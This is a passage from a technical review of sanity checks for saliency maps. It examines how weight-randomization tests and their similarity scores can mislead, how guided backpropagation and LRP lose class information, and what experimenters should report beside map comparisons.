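| Pearson correlation, signed | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| HOG correlation | 1 | 1 | about 0 |
| SSIM, rescaled maps | 1 | between −1 and 1 | about 0 |
| SSIM, raw maps | 0.02 or less | between −1 and 1 | about 0 |
| Mean squared difference, maps divided by root mean square | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Mean squared difference, raw maps, relative to the original's mean square | 0.98 | 4 | 2 |
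| Ratio of mean absolute scores | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |

HOG does not detect the reversal because standard software treats an edge from dark to bright like one from bright to dark. SSIM can also fail to detect it, because in a patch whose mean is far from zero, reversing the signs makes the level and pattern terms both −1, and their product is 1. SSIM falls to −1 only where the patch mean is close to zero.

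The raw mean squared difference responds to all three changes but does not distinguish between them. Any map that is tiny compared with the original gets a value close to 1, whatever its pattern. To find out what changed, an experimenter has to report the size separately, for instance as a ratio of mean absolute scores, along with a signed and an absolute correlation.

Recent studies seldom do this. *FedXCrop* (2026), which tests classifiers of crop diseases, reports one rank correlation for each stage of the cascade, averaged over 40 pictures. When only the final layer was randomized, the correlation was 0.39 for Grad-CAM and 0.75 for SmoothGrad, and *FedXCrop* concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails. Reversing the sign of the random output weights would reverse the sign of a signed SmoothGrad map, so a signed correlation would average zero over many draws. The 0.75 therefore probably comes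 from absolute values. Grad-CAM discards negative scores, so the same reversal would make different regions appear in its map. The gap between 0.39 and 0.75 may partly reflect the two correlations' different responses to a change of sign.

*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* uses two checks whose scores respond to different changes in the attribution map. The randomization check's score stays the same if all the map's values are multiplied by the same positive factor or if all their signs are reversed. The other check shuffles the image's pixels and measures the Euclidean distance between the maps before and after shuffling, which does depend on the size of the values unless the maps are rescaled first. If shuffling made the logits less sensitive to every pixel by the same factor, the second check would register a change, but the randomization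 check's score would register none for the same pair of maps.

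## Whether the unchanged map fits the randomized network

Under the critics' argument, an unchanged map is acceptable only if it correctly describes the randomized network. Guided backpropagation is the natural method to check because it failed the 2018 test most clearly, and Sarpong and Commey still use it as their example of a sanity-check failure. Existing theory is also sufficient to work out what its map of a random network contains.

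### How guided backpropagation recovers the picture

In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) studied a network with one layer of random convolutional filters, followed by a ReLU and a fully connected output layer. They proved that, with enough filters, guided backpropagation returns approximately the input image for any logit. The plain gradient of the same network is approximately Gaussian noise.

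A single image patch y shows why. Let wᵢ be the weights of filter i and vᵢ the weight connecting its unit to the logit, so the patch contributes Σ vᵢ ReLU(wᵢ · y). Unit i is active when wᵢ · y is positive, and the gradient is the sum of vᵢwᵢ over the active units. Because the active filters all lie on the same side as y, their average points roughly along y. In the gradient, about half of them have a positive vᵢ and half a negative one, so their components along y cancel out. Guided backpropagation drops the filters with negative vᵢ, so the remaining sum still resembles the patch.

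The recovery works best with small filters. For filters that cover 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, Nie and colleagues estimate that at most about a thousand are enough to keep the error below 0.1. By the same reasoning, a fully connected layer with N units and d input values gives a picture √(N/d)/π times as strong as the noise. That ratio is 0.05 for a colour image 224 pixels wide and 4,096 units, and they saw only noise. In a random VGG-16, by contrast, the map reproduced every fine detail of a photograph of a tabby cat.

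Dropping the negative terms can make a map wrong. For positive pixel values, the function f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₂) equals x₁, so the second pixel has no effect and the gradient is (1, 0). Guided backpropagation drops the unit with weight −1 and returns (1, 1).

In a random network the error also affects the signs. Reversing the sign of every vᵢ negates the logit, so each pixel that raised the logit now lowers it by the same amount, and a faithful signed map must reverse too. Guided backpropagation returns the picture for both networks, because about half of the weights are positive before and after the reversal, so it must be wrong about at least one of the two networks.

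The unchanged map does partly fit the randomized network. In a deep random network without biases, the logit is roughly c_k‖x‖ when large parts of the image change, and the gradient of this function is c_k x/‖x‖, the image times a constant. With one hidden layer, c_k is proportional to the sum of the output weights, Σvᵢ, and guided backpropagation in effect sums only the positive ones. For 256 units and weights of standard deviation 1, Σvᵢ has a standard deviation of 16 and is as often negative as positive, while the positive weights add up to about 102. Guided backpropagation therefore gets the pattern of this coarse response right, but it gets the sign wrong half the time and usually exaggerates the size by a factor of six or more. Rescaling the maps and taking absolute values would hide both errors.

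Even this defence depends on the architecture. In Nie and colleagues' network, each patch has its own output weights, so one patch may raise the logit, the next may lower it, and a third may hardly affect it. A faithful coarse map would therefore mix strong and weak regions of different signs and would not resemble an intact picture. The defence works better for networks such as Inception v3, which average each feature over all positions before the output layer.

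The 2018 result also needs a correction. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) confirmed a bug in the original code that kept the maps of guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM identical when the randomization reached the early layers. Nie and colleagues' pictures show that the map does change there. The map for trained VGG-16 leaves out much of the background, which reappears in the map for random VGG-16. When Nie and colleagues kept the trained weights up to the last block of convolutions and randomized everything above it, the map looked almost the same as for the fully trained network. The main thing to explain is therefore why randomizing the upper layers barely changes the map.

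### Two logits, one map

That insensitivity can be tested without randomizing the network, by comparing the maps for two of its logits. Nie and colleagues compared the maps for two randomly chosen classes on each of 10,000 ImageNet pictures. In both trained and random VGG-16, the distance between the two maps was much larger for the gradient than for guided backpropagation. They also altered a picture of a panda very slightly so that the trained network classified it as a "busby", a fur hat. The gradient map changed a lot, while the guided backpropagation map hardly changed.

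A randomized output layer computes a new logit from the same features. If a method produces the same map for the trained "panda" and "busby" logits, its unchanged map for the random logit is no evidence that the random logit depends on the same pixels.

Pictures with a single object can hide this weakness, because two logits may well depend on the same region. Sixt and colleagues used a picture with a cat and a dog, and computed maps with the αβ-rule of LRP at α = 1 and β = 0. The maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical. With both maps scaled from 0 to 1, the L1 norm of their difference was 0.000371.

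They traced this to how the rule calculates relevance. With β = 0, LRP passes relevance back only along positive contributions, so each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix without negative entries. Suppose each layer has two units, and each unit passes 60% of its relevance to the unit directly below it and 40% to the other. Class A starts with relevance (1, 0) and class B with (0, 1). After one layer, the relevance is (0.6, 0.4) for class A and (0.4, 0.6) for class B. After three layers, it is (0.504, 0.496) and (0.496, 0.504). After ten layers, the two maps differ by about one part in ten million.

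Sixt and colleagues proved that a long product of such matrices approaches a rank-one matrix if the matrices converge to a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are at right angles. A rank-one matrix can be written as cγᵀ, and multiplying it by any vector v gives c(γ · v), a multiple of c. The upper layers can therefore change only the map's scale and sign. Negative entries can prevent this convergence. If one of the 40% shares in the example becomes −40%, the two classes' relevance vectors are (0.6, 0.4) and (−0.4, 0.6) after one layer, and they stay at right angles however many layers follow.

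To measure the loss in real networks, they fed two random relevance vectors into an upper layer, propagated both back to the input and computed the cosine similarity of the two results. They did this with 200 images and five random vectors for each, on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a six-layer network. Nearly all the modified rules reached a similarity of at least 0.99. For LRP with β = 0, the median similarity exceeded 0.999999 even in the six-layer network. The table summarizes their findings by method.

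| Methods | Information from the later layers |
|---|---|
| LRP with α = 1 and β = 0, deep Taylor decomposition, excitation backpropagation | Lost as depth grows, by the theorem |
| PatternNet, PatternAttribution, LRP with α = 2 and β = 1 | Lost in the experiments |
| LRP with α = 5 and β = 4 | Largely lost on ResNet-50, less so on VGG-16 |
| Basic LRP in the dense layers, αβ-rule in the convolutions | Changes only the coarse brightness of regions on VGG-16; lost on ResNet-50 |
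| Guided backpropagation, DeconvNet, RectGrad | Lost for a different reason, because they clip the gradient |
| DeepLIFT, basic LRP, gradient × input, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM | Kept |
| Occlusion, LIME, SHAP | Kept, because they only change the input and observe the output |

DeepLIFT, which propagates differences from a reference input, keeps the information that the other methods lose because it lets positive and negative contributions influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed that influence, DeepLIFT lost the information too.

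A map can converge to rank one and still be right. If every weight in a network were positive, the rule with β = 0 would give the same map as gradient × input. The network's logits would become nearly proportional to one another as depth grew, so a single map for all of them would be right. But real networks have many negative weights, and in a random network about half are negative. The gradients of these networks do not converge in this way, so a map that does converge leaves out differences that the network still has.

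Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, dispute that these methods ignore the upper layers altogether. They extend Nie and colleagues' theorem to RectGrad, deep Taylor decomposition and LRP with β = 0, and argue that random weights happen to preserve the mechanism that makes the picture reappear. When they deleted most of the weights in the upper layers of VGG-16 instead of randomizing them, the maps lost much of their content. They kept only 0.25% of the inputs to the linear layer and the first row and column of each convolutional kernel.

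This shows that the maps depend on the upper weights in some way, which the unchanged map after randomization had left in doubt, but it does not show that they are faithful. Zheng and colleagues say that the maps show the input information that the network uses, "rather than a score of the inputs", so it is wrong to read them as contributions to a logit. One of the paper's tests of this idea is to feed the map back into the network as if it were an image and check whether the evidence for the decision stays the same, but a method that simply returned the input would get a perfect score on this test.

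Experiments by Zheng and colleagues also weaken one of Binder and colleagues' explanations for why structure survives randomization, which is that units with large activations dominate a random sum. Zheng and colleagues propagated relevance from only the largest 10% of a layer's activations, then from only the smallest 10% of its nonzero activations. In trained VGG-16, the maps differed in the lower layers but not in the higher ones. For these methods, at least, large activations in the upper layers do not seem to keep the map the same.

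### Occlusion results for trained networks

The best evidence for guided backpropagation is the occlusion test in which it and several LRP variants beat the gradient methods. Binder and colleagues ran the test on the first 1,000 images of the ImageNet validation set, using trained ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0 networks. For each map, they took the 30 regions with the highest average scores, replaced them one by one with patches from a blurred copy of the image, and measured how far the network's softmax score fell. The regions were 8 or 15 pixels wide, so together they covered at most about 4% or 13% of a 224×224-pixel image.

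A newer comparison on trained networks supports the same conclusion about guided backpropagation. *Hidden Monotonicity* reports a pixel-flipping test on 566 images. The test replaces the highest-scoring pixels with the image's mean and measures the area under the curve of the logit's fall, where higher is better. On ResNet18, after 20% of the pixels were replaced, guided backpropagation scored 1.757 and integrated gradients 1.226. On VGG16 the scores were 2.302 and 1.851, but for that network the experimenters had chosen the best layer for guided backpropagation on a separate set of images and had not tuned integrated gradients.

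Retraining gives a less favourable result. Sixt and colleagues cite an experiment in which Hooker and colleagues removed the highest-scoring pixels from the training images and retrained the network. They retrained it so that a fall in accuracy could not come from the images looking unusual alone. Guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did equally badly, and worse than a random choice of pixels.

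A map that is the same for every class can also do well in Binder and colleagues' test. Guided backpropagation tends to highlight patches that activate many units in a trained network, and in ImageNet pictures these patches often lie on the only object. Blurring them removes texture and edges that many logits depend on. To find out whether the map explains the target class specifically, an experimenter would have to blur the same regions and compare how much the target logit and other logits fall, preferably in pictures with several objects.

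None of these results shows whether the same regions matter to the randomized network, where removing a region may even raise the logit. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* comes closer because it perturbed the highest-scoring stop in random networks. A test of the scores would also have to perturb a low-scoring stop in the same network and compare how often the decision flips.

### Why noise gets the best randomization scores

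Binder and colleagues give a second reason why the two rankings disagree, based on the similarity score rather than the network. For patches with given means and variances, SSIM depends only on their covariance. If the covariance cannot be negative, SSIM's pattern term is smallest when the covariance is zero, which is its average value for a method that returns independent random numbers. The supplement proves the same for rank correlation. When each map is divided by its root mean square, the mean squared difference between maps is highest for uncorrelated maps, and that maximum is 2 when their means are close to zero. In the experiments, the gradient and integrated gradients came close to 2.

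The theorem needs the assumption about negative covariance. Without it, a map whose ranking reversed after randomization would have a signed rank correlation of −1 and would score better than noise. But noise would still score very well, which is enough for the objection.

Adding noise to a sensible method also improves its score on the test. Suppose the method's maps before and after randomization have a Pearson correlation of 0.5, and this correctly reflects how much the two networks differ. If the method adds independent noise to each map, with the same variance as the map, the correlation falls to 0.25. Both maps are worse, but the method looks more sensitive to the weights. An experimenter can catch this kind of noise by running the method twice on the same network.

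That check does not settle the case of the gradient, which returns the same map every time. Binder and colleagues describe the gradient's noise as "largely decoupled from the actual prediction" in deep networks. But the noise accurately shows how the network responds to tiny changes in the input, though it is little help to someone who wants to know what happens when part of the bird is removed.

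### Scoring a map against the randomized network

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, compared maps with the outputs of the randomized network. To measure what they call infidelity, they changed the input, used the map to predict the change in output, and averaged the squared difference between the predicted and actual changes, so zero is best. They ran the cascade on an Inception network with Xavier initialization. The table gives averages over ten images for integrated gradients, in the usual form and in a "local" form without the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ.

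| Randomized from the output down to | Infidelity, usual form | Infidelity, local form |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (trained network) | 2.84 | 0.0001 |
| Output layer | 0.064 | 0.000002 |
| Mixed_7 | 1,234 | 0.20 |
| Mixed_6 | 12,719,876 | 17,916 |
| Mixed_5 | 826,694 | 14,483 |
| Conv2d_2b | 6,237 | 213 |
| First convolution | 1,360,343 | 3,497 |

Infidelity is in squared units of the output, so it depends on the size of the logits as well as the accuracy of the map. If every logit and every score in the map becomes ten times larger, infidelity becomes 100 times larger although the map is relatively just as accurate. Infidelity fell from 2.84 to 0.064 after the output layer became random, then rose to 12.7 million further down the network. At face value, the maps fit the network better at first and then much worse, and Kokhlikyan and colleagues conclude that the explanations become less trustworthy.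 But compared with the original network, logits about 6.7 times smaller would account for the fall, and logits about 2,100 times larger would account for the rise. Without the size of the logits at each stage, nobody can separate the error of the map from the scale of the output.

A map's infidelity would be easier to interpret alongside that of a map of zeros. The zero map predicts no change, so its infidelity equals the average squared change in the output. If an attribution map has an infidelity of 1,234 and the zero map has 123,400 on the same network, the attribution map misses only 1% of the squared change. If both have 1,234, the attribution map predicts the change no better than the zero map does.

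For the usual form of integrated gradients, Kokhlikyan and colleagues used the whole difference between the image and the reference as the change to the input. The predicted change in output is then the sum of the scores, and the actual change is f(x) − f(x′). By completeness, the two are equal for every network, trained or random, if the integral is exact. The values in that column therefore measure the numerical error from approximating the integral with a finite number of steps. At the worst stage, the root-mean-square gap between the sum of the scores and the output difference was about 3,570.

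Kokhlikyan and colleagues partly acknowledge this. They suspect that random weights make the function rougher and the approximation of integrated gradients less accurate, and they recommend more steps or a smoother network. Infidelity dropped significantly when they replaced ReLU with a smooth version. Their advice is useful for computing integrated gradients on a random network, but a correct total does not show that the attribution went to the right pixels.

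The local form is a better test of individual pixels because it uses small random changes to many pixels at once. But integrated gradients averages slopes along the path from the reference image, and this average need not predict the effect of a small change to the image itself. Some of the infidelity in that column would therefore remain even with a perfectly computed integral and a fixed output scale.

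The results for text look different. In a sentiment classifier based on BERT, the average infidelity stayed below 10⁻¹⁶ at every stage of the cascade, while the median cosine similarity between the original and randomized maps was close to zero. The maps had changed almost completely, yet they seemed to fit each randomized network as well as before. But the appendix also gives an infidelity of 0.75 for a single sentence, "it is such a fantastic movie", before any randomization. A value that large cannot be on the same scale as the averages, so the contrast with Inception may come from different outputs or different processing of the maps as much as from better explanations.

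### What would settle the SplitLRP case

SplitLRP's maps for VGG16 kept a rank correlation of about 1.00 after the last three layers were randomized. This is unsurprising given how the method works. *Hidden Monotonicity* uses the identity ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b at each layer to rewrite the network f as a difference g − h of two networks with non-negative weights. SplitLRP then starts from the output of g for the target class and passes relevance back through the non-negative weights. Sixt and colleagues expect the later layers to lose their influence under these conditions.

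The map might be accurate for g but wrong for f. Suppose that brightening a pixel raises both g and h by 100. The logit stays the same, so the pixel should get a score of zero, but an explanation of g alone gives it a high score. Such cases are likely in deep networks, because g and h lack the cancellation between positive and negative terms that keeps ordinary activations small. According to the paper, the activations in g and h tend to explode.

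The paper's results for trained VGG16 are ambiguous. SplitLRP's highest-scoring pixel lay on the labelled object in 87% of the images, against 46% for random maps. In the pixel-flipping test, however, SplitLRP scored 1.473 after 20% of the pixels were removed, worse than the 1.585 for a random order. This is weak evidence against SplitLRP, because occlusion, which directly measures the effect of hiding regions, scored even lower, at 1.217. Removing scattered pixels probably damages texture all over the picture, which favours a random order over any coarse map.

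A fairer experiment would hide whole regions and record the changes in g, h and f separately, first in the trained network and then with the last three layers randomized. If hiding the high-scoring regions lowers f in both networks, and by more than hiding random regions of the same size, the unchanged map is at least roughly right about both. If g falls but f does not, the map describes g correctly but does not explain the classifier. If f falls only in the trained network, the critics' excuse does not apply to SplitLRP, because the map stayed the same even though the network's behaviour changed.

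## Tests that take the network's outputs into account

For any attribution method, an experimenter could hide parts of the image and record how the target logit changes, as proposed above for SplitLRP. The experimenter would then know whether randomization changed the logit's response to the pixels, as well as whether it changed the map. The table shows what each combination implies.

| | Map changed | Map preserved |
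|---|---|---|
| Logit's response changed | The method depends on the weights, but either map may still be wrong. | At least one of the maps is wrong, provided that the similarity score could have registered the change. |
| Logit's response preserved | At least one of the maps is wrong, unless the experimenter missed a real difference between the networks. | A faithful method would give this result, and so would a method that ignores the network. |

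The ordinary parameter randomization test measures whether the attribution map changed, but not whether the network's output did. A preserved map counts against an attribution method only if the output changed and the score used to compare maps can detect the relevant differences. For example, rank correlation between absolute attribution values cannot detect a reversal of every sign.

The logit's value on the original image isn't enough to identify the row. At x = (1, 1), the functions f(x) = x₁ and f(x) = x₂ both return 1, but their faithful maps are (1, 0) and (0, 1). So the experimenter also has to compare the networks on altered copies of the image. A changed map with an unchanged logit is only a warning sign until the experimenter has tried enough alterations.

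### Networks trained on different tasks

Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which a trained network must use different pixels from those an untrained network would be expected to favour. They did not measure how random networks respond to pixels.

They start from a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first affects the second. The variables are the task T, the image X, the network M (trained or random) and the map S. The map depends on the image and the network, so there are arrows X → S and M → S. The task affects both the trained network and the choice of images, which adds the arrows T → M and T → X. The path M ← T → X → S then links the network to the map through the choice of images, and this is why they call the task a confounder. Their corrected measure averages over tasks:

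Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] · P(T = t | X = x),

where Mₜ is the network trained on task t and M′ is the random network. The 2018 test included only natural tasks, such as recognizing digits.

The task matters because each task produces a different trained network, and a method's map may match the random network's map for one trained network but not for another. "Confounder" is not quite the right word for the task, because the test compares both networks on the same image X, and holding X fixed already blocks the confounding path.

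In the first experiment, they deleted the bottom half of each MNIST digit with probability ½ and trained a network to distinguish damaged digits from whole ones. A whole digit can be an input to both this task and ordinary digit recognition, so both tasks count in the sum for that image. On whole digits, guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for the damage detector and the random network.

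The second experiment used images of digits with a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing added to each. One network learned to identify the added shape and another to identify the digit, both with 99% accuracy. A network can only reach that accuracy by using the relevant object, so the correct region is known for both networks. The maps from guided backpropagation and the plain gradient highlighted that region and looked different from the random network's maps.

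The third experiment used pairs of ImageNet pictures, each 64 pixels wide. One picture came from a group of five classes that included espresso and banana, and the other from a group that included baboon and payphone. The label was the class of the picture from the first group, whichever side it was on. Yona and Greenfeld fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet18 on these pairs until its test accuracy was about 77%. In their example of an espresso beside a baboon, with the fine-tuned network, both methods gave positive scores only to the espresso. With a random ResNet18, and with the pretrained one without fine-tuning, they gave positive scores to both pictures.

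Guided backpropagation therefore passes this version of the test, and Yona and Greenfeld see no reason in the sanity checks to prefer the gradient to it. They judge example maps by eye and report no similarity scores, but this evidence is enough to show that guided backpropagation depends on the weights.

The result is compatible with the finding that randomizing the upper layers hardly changes guided backpropagation maps, because the shape network and the digit network were trained separately and their lower layers could differ too. A stricter experiment would train one network with shared lower layers and two sets of outputs, one for the shape and one for the digit. A faithful map should then move from the shape to the digit when the experimenter changes the target. Guided backpropagation might well fail this test, because its maps for two logits of the same trained VGG-16 differed much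 less than the gradient's did.

### Removing what randomization cannot change

Binder and colleagues suggest correcting the test to account for the parts of a map that should survive randomization. One way is to score only the input features to which the network responds. The experimenter would attribute an intermediate layer's activations to the input and discard every pixel with a score of zero.

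Leaving out black pixels made a large difference for integrated gradients on MNIST. But few pixels of a photograph have no effect on a trained convolutional layer, so this rule would keep nearly all of them. A threshold above zero would discard more, but the result would depend on the experimenter's choice of threshold. The selection also relies on an attribution method, which is the kind of tool being tested. Altering each pixel and measuring the change in the layer's activations would avoid that circularity.

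They also suggest leaving out the part of the function that does not pass through the random weights, such as the signal carried by a skip connection. In the earlier calculation, a constant part whose map varied twice as much as the rest gave a faithful method a correlation of 0.8. Subtracting the constant part lowers that correlation to 0. A method that ignored the random weights would still score 1, so the correction would separate two methods that looked similar before.

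The difficulty is finding the constant part. LRP can isolate it directly, but with other methods the experimenter must first split the function, and the split is exact only if the layers above the skip connection are linear. In a cascade that starts with the output layer, there is no constant part to subtract.

Binder and colleagues acknowledge that their refinements are hard to define formally or must be adapted to each architecture, which would make the test no longer universal. They also see no practical use of a well-trained network that resembles randomizing it from the top down. Without such a use, it is hard to say what an improved test should measure.

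### Influence through the prediction

Karimi, Muandet and colleagues (2022), in *On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction*, compared changes in maps with changes in predictions across thousands of networks. They used an existing collection of 30,000 trained convolutional networks instead of randomizing weights. Each network had three layers and 4,970 parameters, but training choices such as the optimizer, activation function and initialization varied. The networks classified small images from CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers), MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

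One test measures how much a training choice, such as the optimizer, changes the prediction and the map for a given image. It measures both changes with a kernel distance, k(a, a) − 2k(a, b) + k(b, b), where k scores the similarity of two outputs or two maps. It then correlates the changes in the map with the changes in the prediction. The reference is an artificial "explanation" that repeats the prediction, so its correlation is 1.

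For the gradient and integrated gradients, the correlation was higher in more accurate networks but remained moderate. To find out how much of the influence passed through the prediction, Karimi and colleagues shuffled the predictions among the networks, recomputed each map for the prediction its network had received, and repeated the analysis. They interpreted the remaining correlation as an influence of the training choices on the map that bypassed the prediction. They concluded that most of the influence bypassed the prediction for SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM. For all four methods, the gap to the artificial reference grew with accuracy, which they consider worrying because people are more likely to deploy accurate networks.

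However, a faithful map can depend on more than the prediction. Suppose two networks both give the class "ship" a probability of 0.99, but one relies on the hull and the other on the water. Their faithful maps differ even though their predictions are the same. Karimi and colleagues would count this difference as influence that bypasses the prediction, although attribution maps are meant to show such differences. The artificial reference meets their ideal only because it contains no information about pixels.

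The shuffling may also exaggerate the gap for accurate networks. Two accurate networks usually predict the same class for an image, so exchanging their predictions often leaves the target class, and therefore the map, unchanged. The analysis would then show little influence through the prediction even for a perfectly faithful method.

The randomization test could still use this design. An experimenter could randomize the network to many different degrees and plot the change in the map against the change in the logit's response to hidden regions, instead of reporting one similarity score. The two ship networks, which count as the same when compared by their predictions, would then count as different.

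### Entropy instead of similarity

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* proposes two variants of the test, one smooth and one efficient. Because pure noise does very well in the ordinary test, the smooth variant averages each map over about 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing maps. The averaging narrowed the largest difference in SSIM between methods from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.

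The efficient variant does not compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the scores of each map into bins and calculates the entropy of the resulting histogram, H = −Σ p_b log p_b, where p_b is the share of pixels in bin b. The result of the test is the relative rise in entropy after complete randomization:

q = [H(random network's map) − H(trained network's map)] / H(trained network's map).

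If 90% of the scores in the trained network's map fall in one bin and 10% in another, the map's entropy is 0.33. If the scores in the randomized network's map spread evenly over four bins, its entropy is 1.39, and q, the relative increase in entropy, is about 3.3. A method that returns noise for both networks has about the same entropy before and after randomization, so its q is close to 0. This removes most of the advantage that noise has in the ordinary test.

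The histogram does not record where the scores are, so shuffling all the pixels of a map would not change its entropy. A method whose map moved from the bird to the sky after randomization could therefore get q = 0, the same result as a method whose map did not change.

The formula doesn't use the network's outputs either, although its justification depends on them. The paper predicts that a fully random network will have a higher output entropy than a trained one, and therefore a less informative map. It plots the entropy of the class probabilities beside the entropy of the maps, but only as a reference.

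Whether output entropy rises depends on the initialization. If random weights make the logits of a 1,000-class network so small that all classes are about equally likely, the entropy is about ln 1,000, or 6.9. If the random network gives nearly all the probability to one class, as an untrained ResNet-50 did in the experiment by Pellegrino and colleagues, the entropy is close to 0. In the second case, there is no reason to expect a faithful method to produce a more complex map.

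Even when output entropy does rise, it measures how probability is spread over classes, whereas a map's entropy measures how its scores are spread over bins. The paper finds that no method's entropy follows the network's and counts this against all ten methods it tested. But a faithful map need not match the entropy of the class probabilities, so this is weak evidence against the methods.

The new measure reversed part of the 2018 ranking, placing guided backpropagation above the gradient and SmoothGrad. The paper also tested how reliable each version of the test is, meaning whether its scores and rankings stay stable under slight perturbations and change under severe ones. In 16 combinations of dataset, network and set of methods, the efficient variant was the most reliable nine times, the smooth variant seven times and the original never, though some margins were tiny. This comparison does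 not resolve the critics' objection, because a stable score can still be unrelated to faithfulness.

### Scoring each map against its own network

The hypothesis test in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses the behaviour of the random networks directly. The experimenter chooses a statistic T for how well an explanation fits the network it was computed for. For attribution, the paper suggests the correlation between the scores and the actual effects of intervening on the input. The experimenter calculates T for the trained network and for B random ones, each with its own map, and then

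p = (1 + number of random networks with T at least as high as the trained network's)/(B + 1).

Suppose an experimenter hides 50 patches of an image one at a time and finds a correlation of 0.6 between the patches' attribution scores and the resulting drops in the trained network's logit. If 3 of 20 random networks reach 0.6 with their own maps, the p-value is 4/21, or about 0.19.

This p-value is easy to misread when testing attribution methods. A perfectly faithful method would have T = 1 on the trained network and on every random one, so p would be 21/21 = 1. A large p-value would then mean that the method explains random and trained networks equally well, which is not a flaw in a method meant to explain any network it is given.

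The separate values of T are more useful. Suppose the maps of the trained and random networks are almost identical. If T is 0.8 for both networks, the unchanged map fits both. If T is 0.8 for the trained network and 0 for the random one, the method has missed a real change. If T is 0.8 for the trained network and −0.8 for the random one, the patches kept their importance but their effects changed sign. Because T is a correlation, it doesn't grow with the size of the logits, unlike the infidelity measure of Kokhlikyan and colleagues.

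The paper's experiments test linear probes, which are simple models trained to read a property from a network's internal activations, rather than attribution methods. Probes for sentiment did much better than guessing on every layer of a pretrained BERT, but the difference from 100 random copies was not statistically significant on any layer. Probes for parts of speech differed significantly from the random copies only in the middle layers.

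The paper's reading of the part-of-speech result is close to the critics' view of the randomization test. The other layers contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already in the word embeddings and remains after they pass through random layers. In another experiment, the experimenters kept the trained embeddings of a small language model, Pythia-160M, and randomized only the blocks above them. A probe predicted the coordinates of places from their names with an R² of about 0.45 using the embeddings alone, and about 0.38 after all the random blocks. The random network did contain this information, and the comparison showed how much training had added to it.

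In their tests of the weather forecasting network, Lucatelli and colleagues also compared the maps from both the trained and random networks with the input itself, as a control. The spatial patterns of the integrated gradients maps had almost no correlation with the input. But when they ranked the 166 input fields (each one variable at one time), the ranking by attribution partly followed the ranking by the size of the fields' values. So a field might rank high because it affects the forecast or simply because its values are large.

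They separated these explanations by setting each field in turn to its average and recording how much the trained network's prediction changed. The attribution scores predicted these changes better than the sizes of the fields did, both for 50 random predictions and for the 50 with the largest errors. This is good evidence, independent of the randomization test, that the attributions are faithful to the trained network.

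They did not run the same removal test on the random networks, so the comparison lacks a value of T for those maps. That value would be particularly informative here because a skip connection copies the predicted variable's value from six hours earlier straight to the output. Random weights do not affect this connection, so a faithful map of every random network should still give that earlier value a high score. This may account for part of the similarity between the random networks' maps. Checking the randomized forecasts would show how closely they follow the copied value.

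### Two applications from 2026

The crop disease study *FedXCrop* randomized the final layer of a MobileNetV2 classifier and found a correlation of 0.75 between SmoothGrad maps from before and after. It concludes that the maps depend substantially on the structure of the image "rather than on the learned classifier". That conclusion requires knowing how the randomized classifier responds to the same images, which a correlation between maps cannot show.

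The final layer turns 1,280 features into logits for 38 classes and holds only about 2% of the network's parameters. Randomizing this layer leaves the features unchanged. The pictures also each show a leaf in a consistent position on a uniform background, which is the property Yona and Greenfeld warned about. If the original and randomized classifiers both respond mainly to the leaf, faithful maps for both should highlight it.

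The leaf's outline alone could produce a high correlation. Suppose both maps score every leaf pixel above every background pixel and are otherwise unrelated. If the leaf covers a share p of the picture, the rank correlation is 3p(1 − p). The study gives 0.60 as the share of attribution that would fall on the leaf by chance, which is presumably the leaf's share of the area. With p = 0.6, the correlation would be 0.72. The leaf received only 70% to 78% of the attribution, so the real maps separate leaf from background less sharply than this. The outline therefore probably explains some of the 0.75 correlation, but not all of it.

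An experimenter could test whether 0.75 is too high by hiding patches of each picture and recording the change in the target logit with the trained final layer and with the random one. If the sizes of these changes also had a correlation of about 0.75 across patches, SmoothGrad's maps for the two classifiers would be about as similar as they should be. If the correlation were 0.2, the preserved map would count against SmoothGrad. The study's maps explain the predicted class, so the experimenter would also have to state whether the target stayed the same after randomization.

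*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* randomizes ten layers, which probably damages a small network more than a large one, and its score does not take the outputs into account. If the logits before and after randomization had a correlation of 0.1 in a small network and 0.7 in a large one, a faithful method's map should usually change less in the large network. The study's score would then be lower for the large network, and a reader might conclude that the maps depend less on what that network learned. If the study reported the change in the logits beside each score, readers could compare networks with similar damage.

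### What to report beside a map comparison

An experimenter can collect most of the missing information with extra forward passes. Dividing an image into a 7 × 7 grid and hiding one square at a time takes 50 runs per network, including one on the intact image. Testing 40 images on one trained network and 20 random ones takes 42,000 runs, which is modest for a classifier of ordinary size. The following protocol would make a randomization result much easier to interpret.

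1. State how the new weights were drawn, which layers are random and which class each map explains. Repeat the randomization with several seeds.
2. For each stage, report the target logit's mean and its spread across images, before and after randomization. Also report the accuracy and the share of images that receive the most common predicted class.
3. Hide the same regions in both networks and correlate the resulting changes in the target logit, with and without their signs. This estimates how similar two faithful maps should be.
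4. Report the similarity of the maps with and without signs, the ratio of their mean absolute scores before any rescaling, and the similarity between maps of independently randomized networks.
5. Correlate each map's scores for the hidden regions with the changes in its own network's logit.

The regions should be about as large as the changes the map is supposed to describe, since large and small patches can give different results on a random network. What replaces a hidden region also matters, so the experimenter should repeat the third and fifth steps with at least two replacements, such as a blurred copy and the average colour.
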